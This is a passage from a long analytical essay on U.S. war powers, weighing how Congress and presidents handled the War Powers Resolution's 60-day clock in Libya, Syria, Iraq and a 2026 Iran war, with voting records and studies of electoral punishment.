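Several leaders had also accepted that Obama was within the law. On 1 June, after the deadline but before the administration had published its argument about hostilities, the Republican speaker, John Boehner, said that it had met the statute's legal requirements. The Democratic leaders in both chambers later said similar things. Koh collected these quotations for his testimony and picked those that helped him, but they still show how little resistance the argument met from the people best placed to resist it. Fisher, who testified at the same hearing, thought the administration was wrong about hostilities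 and much else.

The two votes also show why it matters so much whether the clock is running. Most House members would neither authorize the operation nor stop it. If the clock is running, the refusal to authorize the operation ends the U.S. role, but if it isn't, the operation can continue until Congress votes to stop it. Obama argued that the clock was not running, which allowed the operation to continue without the House's authorization.

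Members might have voted differently if the operation had depended on them. Rejecting an authorization is easy when everyone knows the planes will fly the next day regardless, and Obama might have won the vote if losing it had meant abandoning NATO in the middle of a campaign. But then Congress would have decided, which was the purpose of the clock.

Libya is strong evidence for the evasion view's explanation of the missed deadline and fairly strong evidence for the abdication view's explanation of what Congress did next. The structural view fits the case least well, though it correctly predicts that most Republicans would refuse to endorse a Democratic president's war.

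### Syria, 2013

Obama did the opposite two years later. In August 2013 Syrian government forces killed many people with chemical weapons near Damascus, a year after Obama had called using such weapons a "red line". The military prepared air strikes, and reporters expected them within days. On 30 August Obama told his advisers that he would ask Congress first.

*The Obama Legal Team and the Lawfulness of Attacking Assad* (Savage, 2016) describes a secret 17-page memo that administration lawyers wrote on the question in late 2012. They thought the president probably had the constitutional authority to order limited strikes on his own, but they recommended asking Congress at the outset because of the trouble over the 60-day clock in Libya. Evading the law in 2011 had evidently caused the administration problems, even though Congress had not stopped it.

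The lawyers worried more about international law. The United States had no United Nations mandate and no claim of self-defense, and the British Parliament had just voted against taking part. Kathryn Ruemmler, the White House counsel, argued that a vote in Congress would make the strikes look more legitimate, though Savage points out that it would not have made them legal under international law.

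Obama gave a further reason on 4 September. He wanted to end the habit in which presidents stretch their authority while Congress will "sit on the sidelines, snipe", a little less if the operation works and a little more if it fails. Ely made nearly the same complaint. Obama had done some of this stretching himself, and he still maintained that he could order the strikes without Congress.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a resolution on the same day, 10 to 7. The full Congress was on summer break until 9 September, and by then press counts suggested that the House would vote no. That day Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. The next day Obama asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote. Syria agreed to surrender its declared stockpile, no strike followed, and neither chamber held a final vote.

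Syria is weak evidence for the abdication view, because congressional leaders delayed the vote at Obama's own request and so did not clearly dodge it. A committee had voted within a week of his request for authorization, and Congress had been back for only a day when he asked it to wait. The case can still look like avoidance, since the president had asked for a vote, the facts were public and he would not have vetoed an authorization. Many members were surely relieved by the delay.

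The case that Congress effectively restrained Obama is better. He had planned a strike, turned to Congress, found he was likely to lose, and did not strike. This is the kind of influence without a recorded vote that Waxman describes. But the Russian offer gave Obama a good reason to stop at the same moment, so Congress may not have been what stopped him. If Russia had offered nothing and the House had voted no, he would have had to accept the result or strike anyway, and nobody knows which he would have chosen. The threat of force may also have helped produce the Syrian concession, in which case it mattered that Congress had not yet voted down the strike.

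Any restraint also depended on Obama's decision to ask. In April 2017 President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after another chemical attack without asking Congress, and members had nothing to vote on beforehand. Together the two episodes moderately support the structural view's claim that Congress can influence presidents without voting, and give some support to the evasion view's claim that presidents largely decide whether Congress gets a say.

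### When Congress did authorize war

Members of Congress do not always avoid decisions about war. In 1991, 2001 and 2002, the president asked Congress to act, and both chambers passed a law authorizing force before the main fighting began.

The vote before the 1991 Gulf War is the strongest counterexample to the abdication view. President George H. W. Bush said publicly that he did not need Congress's approval but then asked for it, according to a Senate resolution quoted by the Office of Legal Counsel (2002). About 400,000 U.S. troops were already in the region, Democrats controlled both chambers, and nobody knew how many Americans would die. Under the blame-avoidance model, members should stay silent about a war this uncertain. Instead, they approved it by 250 votes to 183 in the House and by only 52 to 47 in the Senate, which put nearly every member on record.

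Ely's reply that Bush had to ask Congress is partly fair. Congress did not demand the vote early, and by January a refusal would have meant bringing home an army that Bush had sent without congressional approval. But a legislature determined to avoid responsibility could have put off even a direct request. The large minority that voted no also counts against the idea that members felt trapped into saying yes.

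The authorization that followed the September 11 attacks does much less to distinguish the three views, because all of them predict that Congress will approve force when the country has just been attacked and almost every voter wants a response. It passed the Senate 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. The law did leave the president to determine who was responsible for the attacks.

The vote on Iraq in October 2002 is harder to classify. Members recorded their positions less than a month before congressional elections, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, which suggests that their main aim was not to avoid being counted. However, they did not quite decide to go to war. Yoo (2002) notes in *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002* that the law let President George W. Bush use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate". In the five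 months between the vote and the invasion, several members who had voted yes said that the purpose was to strengthen Bush's position at the United Nations.

The Bush administration accepted Congress's support but did not concede that it had needed the vote. *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002), a Justice Department opinion written that same month, treated the authorization as a supplement to a power the president already had. Congress had taken a public position but left the final choice to the president. The 2002 vote therefore counts against the claim that members will not vote, but it gives moderate support to the claim that they prefer someone else to decide.

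Timing seems to explain much of the difference between these authorizations and the votes on Kosovo and Libya. In 1991 and 2002, a refusal might have kept the country out of a war, and members had to take that possibility seriously. In 1999 and 2011, the bombing had been going on for weeks when Congress voted, and neither president treated a refusal as binding. Syria fits this pattern because Obama asked before acting, and many members seriously prepared to vote on his request.

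Presidents choose when to ask Congress for approval. Both Bushes asked before large wars that they had reason to think Congress would support, and other presidents may have avoided asking because they expected to lose. The successful authorizations therefore make Congress look more willing to decide than it might have been if every president had asked. Syria is the main case in which a president asked early and seemed likely to lose, and the vote never took place.

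## Do voters punish legislators for votes on war?

The abdication view assumes that legislators put their seats at risk by casting a recorded vote on war and stay safe by avoiding one. Ely inferred this from how members behaved, which doesn't show whether voters actually punish war votes. Political scientists have studied that question mainly through the October 2002 vote to authorize the Iraq war. Nearly every member took a side, and just before the 2006 elections 56% of Americans told pollsters that invading had been a mistake, so if voters ever punish a vote for war, they should have done so in those elections.

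### The 2006 House elections

Democrats gained 30 House seats in 2006 and took control of the chamber, but some districts moved much further than others. To explain the difference, Grose and Oppenheimer (2007), in *The Iraq War, Partisanship, and Candidate Attributes*, measured the change in the Democratic vote share since 2004 in 186 Republican-held and 137 Democratic-held seats. They then estimated how much of the change was associated with the member's 2002 vote on the Iraq war and with the number of soldiers from the district who died in Iraq in 2006, after allowing for campaign spending, scandals and whether the incumbent was running again.

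Voting for the Iraq war reduced Republicans' vote share by an estimated 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around the lower figure runs from a gain of about 0.6 points to a loss of 3.7, so the true penalty could be zero. Grose sounded more certain in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study finds Iraq war hurt Republican not Democratic House members* (2008), where he said that any Republican who had voted for the war received fewer votes than those who had not been in Congress at the time.

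As Grose's remark implies, the study mostly compared Republicans who voted yes with Republicans who arrived later. Newer members may differ from older ones in other ways. Only four Republicans who ran again in 2006 had voted no, and two of them, Jim Leach of Iowa and John Hostettler of Indiana, still lost their seats.

Deaths had a much clearer effect. For every two soldiers a Republican district lost in 2006, the Democratic share rose by about one more point. For a Republican incumbent who had voted for the war, the predicted swing to the Democrats was 4.4 points in a district with no deaths and 8.3 points in a district with nine, the most in the data. The difference is about as large as the effect of a personal scandal.

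Democrats provide a better test of the vote's effect because they had split. Among those running again, 54 had voted for the war and 103 against it. Grose and Oppenheimer found no difference in how the two groups did, and a district's war deaths made no difference to Democrats' results either. Voters apparently blamed the president's party for the war and largely ignored how individual Democrats had voted.

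### The Senate and the casualty lists

Kriner and Shen (2007), in *Iraq Casualties and the 2006 Senate Elections*, found a similar pattern in the Senate. Between 2000 and 2006, Republican candidates' share of the vote fell further in states and counties where more local soldiers had died or been wounded. According to Good Authority, casualties reduced the vote for Republican incumbents in the hardest-hit states by two to four points, which may have decided the close races in Missouri and Virginia.

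However, the Senate races provide almost no evidence about the effect of the 2002 vote, because twelve of the fourteen Republican senators who sought re-election had voted for the war. The other two were Lincoln Chafee of Rhode Island, the only Republican senator to vote no, and Jim Talent of Missouri, who joined the Senate after the vote. Both lost, so their races give little reason to think that avoiding a yes vote protected senators, though two cases prove little.

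Some evidence from Vietnam suggests that a senator's position on a war can matter. Grose and Oppenheimer cite a study by Scott Gartner, Gary Segura and Bethany Barratt, which found that war deaths reduced senators' winning margins between 1966 and 1972, but less so for senators who opposed the war. But opposing a war for years is much more visible than casting one roll-call vote. Even in 2006, many voters may have heard little about their representative's record. Dulio and Trumbore (2009), in *Running on Iraq or Running from Iraq?*, examined more than 400 television advertisements from 47 competitive House races and found that the war was less central to them than news coverage had implied.

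Musgrave reviewed several of these studies in *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* and concluded that the electoral punishment was mostly local and fairly modest. Even a modest penalty can frighten a member who expects a close race, but most members do not face close races.

### Punishment within the party

General election results may understate how much voters punish legislators for their votes on war. A Democrat who opposed the war had little reason to punish a Democratic incumbent by electing a Republican, but in a primary the same voter could choose another Democrat.

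Some voters punished legislators for supporting the Iraq War. In 2006 Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut, a prominent Democratic supporter of the war, lost his primary to an antiwar challenger, although he kept his seat by running as an independent. The better-known case is the 2008 Democratic presidential primary. Hillary Clinton had voted for the war as a senator, while Barack Obama had spoken against it as an Illinois state legislator. Obama used the contrast throughout the campaign and won narrowly.

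Many politicians concluded that Clinton's 2002 vote for the Iraq war lost her the presidency. It may have, but the 2008 primary was so close that almost any disadvantage could have been decisive, including her campaign's weak organization in caucus states. Candidates who had voted for the war won the nomination in other years. John Kerry beat Howard Dean, the war's leading critic, in 2004, Clinton won in 2016, and Joe Biden won in 2020. The vote seems to have hurt candidates most when the war was unpopular and a credible rival had opposed it from the start.

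Obama had no recorded vote to defend, but he had publicly opposed the war while it was still popular, which is the risk that members supposedly avoid. The 2008 election therefore does not show that silence is safe either.

### Is silence safer?

No one has directly measured whether staying silent on a war protects legislators from voters. Almost no one in Congress stayed silent on Iraq, and voters have seldom cared enough about smaller wars for an effect to show up in election returns.

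The 2006 results suggest that Republicans would not have gained much by avoiding votes on the war. Republican candidates who had never voted on it also lost ground, because voters were angry with Bush and his party. A penalty that falls on every Republican, however he voted, gives them a reason to want the war to end but no reason to avoid voting on it. Voting on the war was safe for Democrats in the general election, and avoiding a vote probably would have been too.

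These results may understate the electoral risk of voting on war, because members try to avoid votes that would hurt them, and election returns don't show the penalties they avoided. Members from antiwar districts are more likely to vote no, and those who cannot find a safe position may work to keep the question off the floor. The effect of a member's vote is also hard to separate from the effect of party, since nearly all Republicans voted the same way in 2002.

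Members who vote for a war can also limit the political damage later by turning against it. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *How Congress Can Still Influence Trump's Iran War* notes that as the costs of Iraq rose, longtime hawks such as the Democratic representative John Murtha and the Republican senator John Warner began to speak out against the war. This is the parachute Johnson described, and it makes a yes vote less of a commitment than either side tends to assume.

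Members may still fear these votes more than the evidence warrants. In 2014, as the United States began bombing the Islamic State, Representative Jack Kingston said that many people would like to stay on the sidelines, where they could "denounce it if it goes bad, and praise it if it goes well". The abdication view's account of motives depends only on what members believe, so it can be right even if voters are more forgiving than members think. In that case, a rule that forced members to vote would do them less political harm than they fear.

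### Do voters mind when a president acts alone?

Legislators could also lose votes by staying silent if voters expected Congress to vote and resented members who let the president decide. *Public Opinion on Congressional Approval for Military Force* (Goldberg 2026) combined 47 survey results going back to 1980 and found that a majority had consistently wanted presidents to obtain congressional approval before using force. In 2026, about 70% did.

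But many people want congressional approval mainly when the other party holds the presidency. Between 1990 and 2026, 88% of Democrats wanted it when a Republican was president and 60% when a Democrat was. Among Republicans, the figures were 79% under Democratic presidents and 56% under Republican ones.

Republican support for seeking congressional approval also falls once the fighting starts. Goldberg pooled surveys taken around the January 2026 raid on Venezuela and the start of the Iran war. The share of Republicans who said Trump should seek approval beforehand was 59%, while 26% said afterward that he should have. Democrats stayed at about 95%. The before and after figures come from separate surveys with different wording, which may explain some of the Republican drop but probably not all of one this large. A Republican member of Congress who demands a vote on a war already under way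 therefore has little support from Republican voters.

In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, Reeves and Rogowski used a survey experiment to test whether people act on the principle when they judge a particular leader. They described an imaginary presidential candidate to a national sample of about 1,700 adults. The candidate wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe to deter a Russian invasion. Some people read that he would act without Congress, others read that he would work with Congress to pass a bill, and the rest read nothing about his method.

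| Effect of promising to act without Congress | Compared with no stated method | Compared with passing a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the candidate | −7 points | −3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Approval of how he would handle the issue | −12 points | −6 points |
| Belief that he respects the rule of law | −22 points | −19 points |

People clearly saw acting alone as less lawful, but this changed their support for the candidate only a little. The effect was larger when the same researchers asked about legalizing medical marijuana. The researchers also did not name the candidates' parties, which removed the strongest reason people usually have for excusing a president.

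Partisanship matters more when people are asked about a real president. In *When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns*, Christenson and Kriner (2016) told half of a sample that Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation and the other half that he was doing it alone. Support was 73% in the first group and 71% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. They report similar partisan patterns in foreign policy and for George W. Bush.

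*Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) found that opposition in Congress significantly reduced public support for several unilateral actions, including Obama's air strikes against the Islamic State. So when members of Congress stay silent, they avoid blame and also spare the president criticism that would have reduced his support.

### The president's reason to ask

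When legislators avoid blame for a war, much of it falls on the president. The political scientist Patrick Hulme calls this a "loss responsibility cost", meaning the political damage a leader suffers for using force and failing. In Lawfare, he argues that presidents foresee this damage and that it deters them from many operations they would otherwise like to order. Members of Congress who dodge votes and then attack failed wars thereby restrain the president, even if they don't intend to.

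A vote in Congress can also protect a president from blame, which the evasion view misses by treating the vote as an obstacle. George H. W. Bush wanted Congress on record before the 1991 Gulf War so that, if the fighting went badly, members could not "paint their asses white and run with the antelopes". *Obama, Congress, and Audience Costs* (Burns and Stravers 2020) attributes a less flattering motive to Obama than the one he gave for requesting a vote on Syria in 2013, interpreting the request as an attempt to shift the blame over his "red line" to Congress.

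Congressional approval is worth more to a president when a failed operation would hurt him more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he loses 2 points in delay and effort by asking Congress, and that approval would halve the blame he takes if the operation failed. A raid has a 10% chance of failing, and he would lose 10 points if it did. Approval saves him an average of 0.5 points (0.1 × 0.5 × 10), so he does not ask. A large war has a 40% chance of failing, and he would lose 50 points if it did. Approval saves him an average of 10 points (0.4 × 0.5 × 50), so he asks if he expects Congress to say yes. Members of Congress gain little by voting on the raid, because he will order it anyway.

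This fits the record reasonably well, since Congress has authorized every major war since Korea. By Hulme's count, the deadliest operations that presidents have begun alone since then, in Panama and Somalia, killed fewer than 25 Americans in combat, compared with more than 30,000 in Korea. He also coded speeches in Congress about nearly 200 crises since the Second World War and found that presidents rarely risked many American lives unless members had voiced support beforehand. On this account, members often wanted the smaller operations but let the president take the political risk.

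The pattern, however, rests on only a handful of large wars since Korea. It is also hard to tell whether presidents followed opinion in Congress or helped create it, since they lobby members before a crisis turns into a war.

No one has shown how much a vote in Congress reduces the blame a president receives for a failed war. Reeves and Rogowski note an experiment by Kriner in which authorization raised support for a proposed military action, but it did not measure blame after a failure. The closest test of blame comes from survey experiments about the United Nations, in which Americans were less likely to blame their own government for unexpected difficulties in an intervention when the Security Council had approved it unanimously than when the Council had been divided. A close vote in Congress, like the Senate's 52 to 47 in 1991, might therefore protect a president less than a lopsided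 one.

The Trump administration has so far declined this insurance over Iran. Jewish Insider (2026) reported in May that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators the administration neither planned to seek approval for resuming operations nor thought it needed to. In a July speech carried by PBS Wisconsin, Senator Tammy Baldwin said the conflict had killed 18 American service members and cost at least $37.5 billion. Those figures are far below the scale at which Hulme would expect a president to need Congress. Presidents also have less to fear from acting without a congressional vote when their own voters stop asking for one once the bombing starts.

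## The Iran war of 2026 as a test

The war with Iran was public from its first day, so nobody in Congress could plausibly claim not to have known about it. Opponents forced eleven Senate votes on the war in its first four months, and few members could stay off the record. An argument over Venezuela a few weeks before the war had already shown how senators might behave.

### Venezuela in January

Within a week of the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a joint resolution against further military action in Venezuela without Congress's approval, according to Al Jazeera's *US Senate defeats war powers resolution designed to rein in Trump*. Tim Kaine led the effort for the Democrats, and Rand Paul was the only Republican co-sponsor. Four other Republicans voted to advance it: Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Josh Hawley and Todd Young. Trump wrote that the five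 Republicans "should never be elected to office again".

On 14 January the Senate killed the resolution without voting on its merits. Its fast track covers only resolutions that remove U.S. forces from hostilities. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that with no troops in Venezuela "there is nothing to terminate" (States Newsroom, *War powers resolution fails in US Senate after 2 Republicans flip*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, pointed to the 16,000 service members then deployed in the Caribbean. Hawley and Young switched sides, leaving the Senate tied 50 to 50, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in Risch's favor (Reuters, *US Senate narrowly blocks effort to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers*, 2026).

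Executive branch lawyers have long read "hostilities" narrowly to stop the 60-day clock. In January senators used a similar reading to deny the resolution the Senate's fast-track procedure, which a president's lawyers cannot do. NOTUS (2026) called the maneuver an "off-ramp" for Hawley and Young, who could drop the resolution without directly reversing their earlier votes. This is close to Ely's account of a Congress that avoids responsibility for decisions about war.

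In return, Young got two promises from Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Rubio wrote in a letter that the administration would ask Congress before starting "major military operations in Venezuela", and he agreed to appear before Risch's committee. Kaine thought these promises were inadequate but said senators would not have won them without the resolution. Young had concluded that the resolution was "all a communications exercise", presumably because Trump would have vetoed it. If so, a written promise may have been worth more than a symbolic win.

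But the promise covered only one country, and only operations the administration considered major. About six weeks later, Trump began a much larger war with Iran without asking Congress.

### A war declared over

The 60-day clock for Iran ran out on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because U.S. and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. His case for continuing depended on the ceasefire, because he acknowledged that hostilities had begun on 28 February and so gave up the usual defense that a vague report had never started the clock.

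The military campaign had not stopped in any ordinary sense. The Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and a blockade is traditionally an act of war. On 19 April U.S. forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and marines boarded it. Three days after Trump's letter, the administration launched Project Freedom, which assigned 15,000 service members to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces reportedly attacked U.S. forces more than ten times in the first two days, and U.S. forces fired back. Trump suspended the operation on 6 May, but some exchanges of fire continued.

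Anderson points out that the law covers imminent hostilities as well as exchanges of fire. Imminent hostilities were defined in 1975 as a serious risk from hostile fire. Ships enforcing a blockade against a country they were bombing a few weeks earlier face that risk, so Trump's argument fails even under the narrow definition his predecessors used.

It also differs from earlier attempts to split one conflict into many, in which administrations filed a new report after each clash. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the original campaign, but by 8 May the administration had filed no public report on it, on the blockade or on the captured ship. The president had to report these operations if they were new, and if they were part of the original campaign, it is hard to see how the old hostilities had ended.

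Trump also had fewer fallback legal arguments than in his first term. In 2020 his administration cited the 2002 Iraq authorization to justify killing Qassem Soleimani, but Congress repealed that law in late 2025.

This is strong evidence for the evasion view. On 1 May, opponents of the war did not have a majority in either chamber. The clock was designed to end a war without such a majority, and it would have ended this one if Trump had accepted that it was still running.

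### Fifty votes

By Anderson's count, seven joint resolutions in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions in the House failed before opponents of the war won a vote. Most Republicans voted against the resolutions, and most Democrats voted for them.

The deadline seems to have changed a few votes, even though Trump claimed to have met it. Collins first supported a resolution on 30 April, the day before the deadline. Murkowski joined her in May on the seventh attempt, the first since the deadline had passed, as States Newsroom's *US Senate again rejects resolution to force authorization for Iran war* (2026) reported. Murkowski explained that Congress had let the 60 days pass without either authorizing the war or halting it, and that she thought it was time for a debate, according to Fox News' *Senate Republicans narrowly block Democrats' effort to end Iran conflict* (2026).

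Anderson lists two other reasons for the shift: the war was becoming less popular, and challengers backed by Trump had defeated several Republican incumbents. One of those incumbents, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, became the fourth Republican senator to vote regularly against the war, after Paul, Collins and Murkowski.

Even with four Republicans on their side, opponents of the war were one vote short of a Senate majority. Republicans held 53 seats, and the Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat who consistently supported the war, so opponents could count on 46 votes from the Democratic side and 50 with the four Republicans. With every senator present, the vote would have been tied, and a tied motion fails even without the vice president's vote. The opponents could win only when more supporters of the war than opponents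 were absent.

They first won on 19 May, when the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take Kaine's joint resolution out of committee, as Voteview's *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 788* (2026) records. Three senators did not vote. Democrats then held the resolution back until they could be sure of passing it.

In the House, Republican leaders postponed a vote on 20 May because they apparently expected to lose it. They could not delay for long, because concurrent resolutions have a fast track there. On 3 June four Republicans joined the Democrats, and the House passed its resolution by 215 votes to 208.

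On 16 June the Senate voted 48 to 47 to block another war powers resolution, just after the White House and Iran had announced a framework agreement for a longer ceasefire and peace talks. Five senators missed the vote (Al-Monitor, 2026). Michael Bennet, Cory Booker and Bernie Sanders would probably have supported the resolution, while the Republicans Mitch McConnell and Hawley would probably have opposed it. With all five present, the vote would probably have tied again.

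### 23 and 24 June

A week later the Senate passed the House's nonbinding resolution. The next day it refused to take up Kaine's binding one.

| | 23 June | 24 June |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | House concurrent resolution | Kaine's joint resolution |
| Question | Whether to pass it | Whether to take it up |
| For | 50 | 47 |
| Against | 48 | 50 |
| Voted "present" | None | Paul |
| Absent | McConnell, McCormick | McConnell, Bennet |
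| Republicans in favor | Cassidy, Collins, Murkowski, Paul | Collins, Murkowski |

Two Republicans missed the vote on 23 June. McConnell was in the hospital, and Dave McCormick was on Air Force One with Trump. A White House official blamed "Republican absences" for the result and said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The absences did matter, because the resolution would have failed on a tie if both men had voted against it. Washington Examiner's *Senate rebukes Trump on Iran war with symbolic resolution* (2026) instead credits the return of Bennet, who had missed earlier votes to campaign for governor of Colorado. But with both Republicans away, the resolution would have passed by 49 votes to 48 without him.

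Trump berated Republican senators over the vote at lunch the next day. Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*, describe his argument with Cassidy, who told him that a war supposed to last four weeks had gone on for four months. Trump called Cassidy a "lunatic". Cassidy said afterward that he would keep voting against the war until he got a briefing. A few hours later, Vance and Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, briefed him at the White House.

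That night John Thune, the Republican majority leader, brought up Kaine's resolution himself. Democrats had been waiting for a better moment, and Thune could see that this one was bad for them. Cassidy voted no. Paul voted "present", which counts for neither side. Paul said in a post, quoted in Rimmer's *Senate walks back rebuke of Trump over Iran war*, that his view of the war had not changed but that Trump had asked him to consider the negotiations with Iran. The Senate then recessed until 13 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Wednesday, June 24, 2026* (2026).

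The roll call in the Congressional Record only weakly supports the idea that senators will condemn a war when their vote cannot stop it and back down when it can. Of the 97 senators who took part on both days, only Cassidy and Paul voted differently. If both had voted as they did on 23 June, Kaine's resolution would still have failed on a 49–49 tie, because McCormick was back and Bennet was absent. Their switch would also have defeated it with the previous day's attendance, by 49 to 48.

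Cassidy and Paul had also supported joint resolutions before, so the prospect of a binding law does not explain why they changed their votes. Kaine's resolution was not much more likely to end the war than the House's, because it was binding only if it became law, and Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it. Both resolutions also directed Trump to withdraw from hostilities but let U.S. forces defend against attacks.

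The pressure on two senators changed overnight. Of their explanations, Cassidy's is harder to reconcile with the view that Congress guards its powers. He had demanded information, and when the administration gave it to him privately, he stopped demanding that the war end. He had already lost his primary, so fear of losing his seat cannot explain the switch.

### Was it a first?

Before the resolution of 23 June, both chambers had already told a president to withdraw, in the Yemen and Iran joint resolutions that Trump vetoed in 2019 and 2020. The 2020 measure won 55 votes in the Senate, eight of them Republican, as ProPublica's *Senate Vote 52* shows. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported for Reuters that the June resolution was the first time both chambers had done so since the War Powers Resolution became law in 1973, but this is true only of concurrent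 resolutions.

The Senate opposed a possible war with Iran in 2020 by a wider margin than it opposed the actual war in 2026, when half as many Republicans broke with Trump. Members of Congress may find it easier to object to a war that has not started, or Trump may have had a stronger hold on his party in his second term.

The resolution may still matter in court. Executive branch lawyers treat Congress's past silence as support for the president's power to use force, and Anderson argues a resolution passed by both chambers undercuts this claim. In a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He did not say Congress had to express its will in a statute.

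Some judges have also suggested they would hear a war powers case if Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse". The June resolution is some evidence of such an impasse, and it came three months before NIAC Action sued over the war. The plaintiffs must still show a concrete injury. Anderson thought in May that service members affected by the operations would have the clearest claim.

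Government lawyers can reply that the Senate rejected a similar measure the next day. Trump quickly made the political version of this argument, writing on the night of 24 June that "this vote puts Iran on notice!"

### Back to bombing

The ceasefire did not last, and by 23 July U.S. forces were striking Iran again. That day the House passed another resolution against the war, with four Republicans joining the Democrats, and the Senate rejected a separate one soon afterward (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*, 2026). Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator and former Navy SEAL, argued that passing it would send the wrong message to troops fighting "a just war". Some Democrats disagreed with each other about how to respond, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

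The new strikes undercut the letter of 1 May. If the hostilities had merely paused, the original deadline had passed almost three months earlier. If they had ended in April, the new strikes started a new 60-day limit. Since the strikes had resumed by 23 July, it would have expired by 23 September at the latest, unless the new hostilities had also ended by then.

In September the House voted against the war again, by 220 to 204. On 24 September another attempt failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50.

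By then the House had opposed the war three times under a Republican majority, and the margin had grown from 7 votes in June to 16. The Senate had passed only one resolution, in June, with two supporters of the war absent. That vote and the one in May to take Kaine's resolution out of committee both came during the ceasefire. Attendance explains this pattern at least as well as the possibility that senators would oppose the war only when stopping it seemed to have few drawbacks. The margins were small, and the Senate had rejected other resolutions during the same ceasefire.

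### An election, and then the money

Democrats campaigned against the war and won both chambers in November. They will have comfortable majorities from January 2027, but Anderson notes that they will be short of the 60 senators needed to overcome a filibuster and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. He thinks they will have to attach limits on the war to legislation that Trump does not want to veto, and that they will still need some Republican votes.

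Their first opportunity comes before January, because government funding expires on 11 December and Republicans need Democratic votes in the Senate to extend it. The administration also wants billions of dollars to replace munitions. Senators Tammy Duckworth, Kaine and Jeff Merkley have proposed giving it some of that money in exchange for a ban on funding offensive operations against Iran, including the blockade, unless Congress authorizes them. ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026) reports that the proposal would still let U.S. forces defend themselves, gather intelligence, evacuate Americans and give allies some support. The administration would have to notify Congress of any defensive operation within three days.

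"To use the power of the purse to stop a war is unusual," Kaine said. "Congress doesn't do it."

Some Republicans are interested in the proposal. Hawley, who had voted against taking up Kaine's resolution in June, said it "seems pretty sensible to me" and that he did not support offensive action in Iran. Thune said he would like to think the two parties could reach a deal. But Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, reportedly said he would not support any funding bill that limited what the president could do in Iran (Rainey 2026, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*).

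Democrats disagree about whether to threaten a shutdown. Rosa DeLauro, who is expected to replace Cole as chair in January, doubts that they should, because "shutting the government down does not end the war". That is true, but the threat is also why Republicans are negotiating. If Democrats promised in advance to keep the government open, they would have only the munitions money to bargain with.

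As of 5 December the two parties had not reached an agreement, though White House officials were taking part in the talks and Thune hoped to finish over the weekend. Trump would have to sign any deal, and he has shown little willingness to end the blockade.

A deal might not end the war even if Trump signed it, because the proposal would still fund defensive operations and he has repeatedly described the war as defensive. A ban on offensive operations could therefore lead to the same kind of dispute over one word that "hostilities" has caused since 1973. The blockade is an exception because the proposal names it. The deal might also have no immediate effect. According to Rainey, the draft is meant to stop the use of new funds, and Trump has said that money for the campaign will last until about the end of January, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Congress in talks to restrict military funding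 against Iran* reports.

### What members had to fear

The election result shows that supporting the war was not safe for Republicans as a party. It does not prove that voters punish legislators for supporting an unpopular war, because the war had also made life more expensive. Senator Dick Durbin told the Senate on 24 June that gasoline had risen to an average of $4.56 a gallon and that Moody's Analytics put the war's total cost to the United States at $132 billion.

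However, a national swing cannot show whether voters cared how their own representative had voted. In 2006, voters punished Republicans for Iraq but largely ignored how individual Democrats had voted on the war. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of 2026, and voters had many other reasons to be unhappy with the party in power.

Republican members risked angering Trump, who had already helped to defeat incumbents in primaries, if they voted against the war, and other voters in November if they voted for it. For most of them, the risk from Trump was probably larger before the primaries and the risk from other voters larger afterward.

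The record fits this only loosely. Cassidy turned against the war around the time he lost his primary, which suggests that he had felt constrained before. But John Cornyn of Texas also lost his primary to a challenger endorsed by Trump, and he voted against the resolutions on both 23 and 24 June, even though he had become more critical of the president. Collins had a reason to distance herself from the war because her seat was on the ballot in November, but Murkowski, who does not face voters until 2028, changed sides soon afterward. Views about the war itself seem to have influenced at least some members' votes.

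Hawley may have changed his position after the election because he learned that the war was losing his party votes. Or he may have seen that Republicans were about to lose control of Congress and could get more in return for their agreement in December than in January.

### Scoring the three views

None of the three views predicted every stage correctly.

| What happened | Evasion view | Abdication view | Structural view |
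|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate dropped the Venezuela resolution on a point of order | Did not expect senators to adopt the president's argument | Expected members to avoid a direct decision | Expected party pressure and side deals |
| Trump declared hostilities over while the blockade continued | Expected it | Made no clear prediction | Made no clear prediction |
| The Senate rejected seven resolutions, mostly along party lines | Expected it only if most senators supported the war | Expected fewer direct votes | Expected it |
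| Both chambers passed a resolution and Trump ignored it | Expected it | Did not expect a majority to act | Expected it only if some of Trump's party broke with him |
| Two senators backed off the next day | Made no clear prediction | Expected members to back off | Expected party pressure to work |
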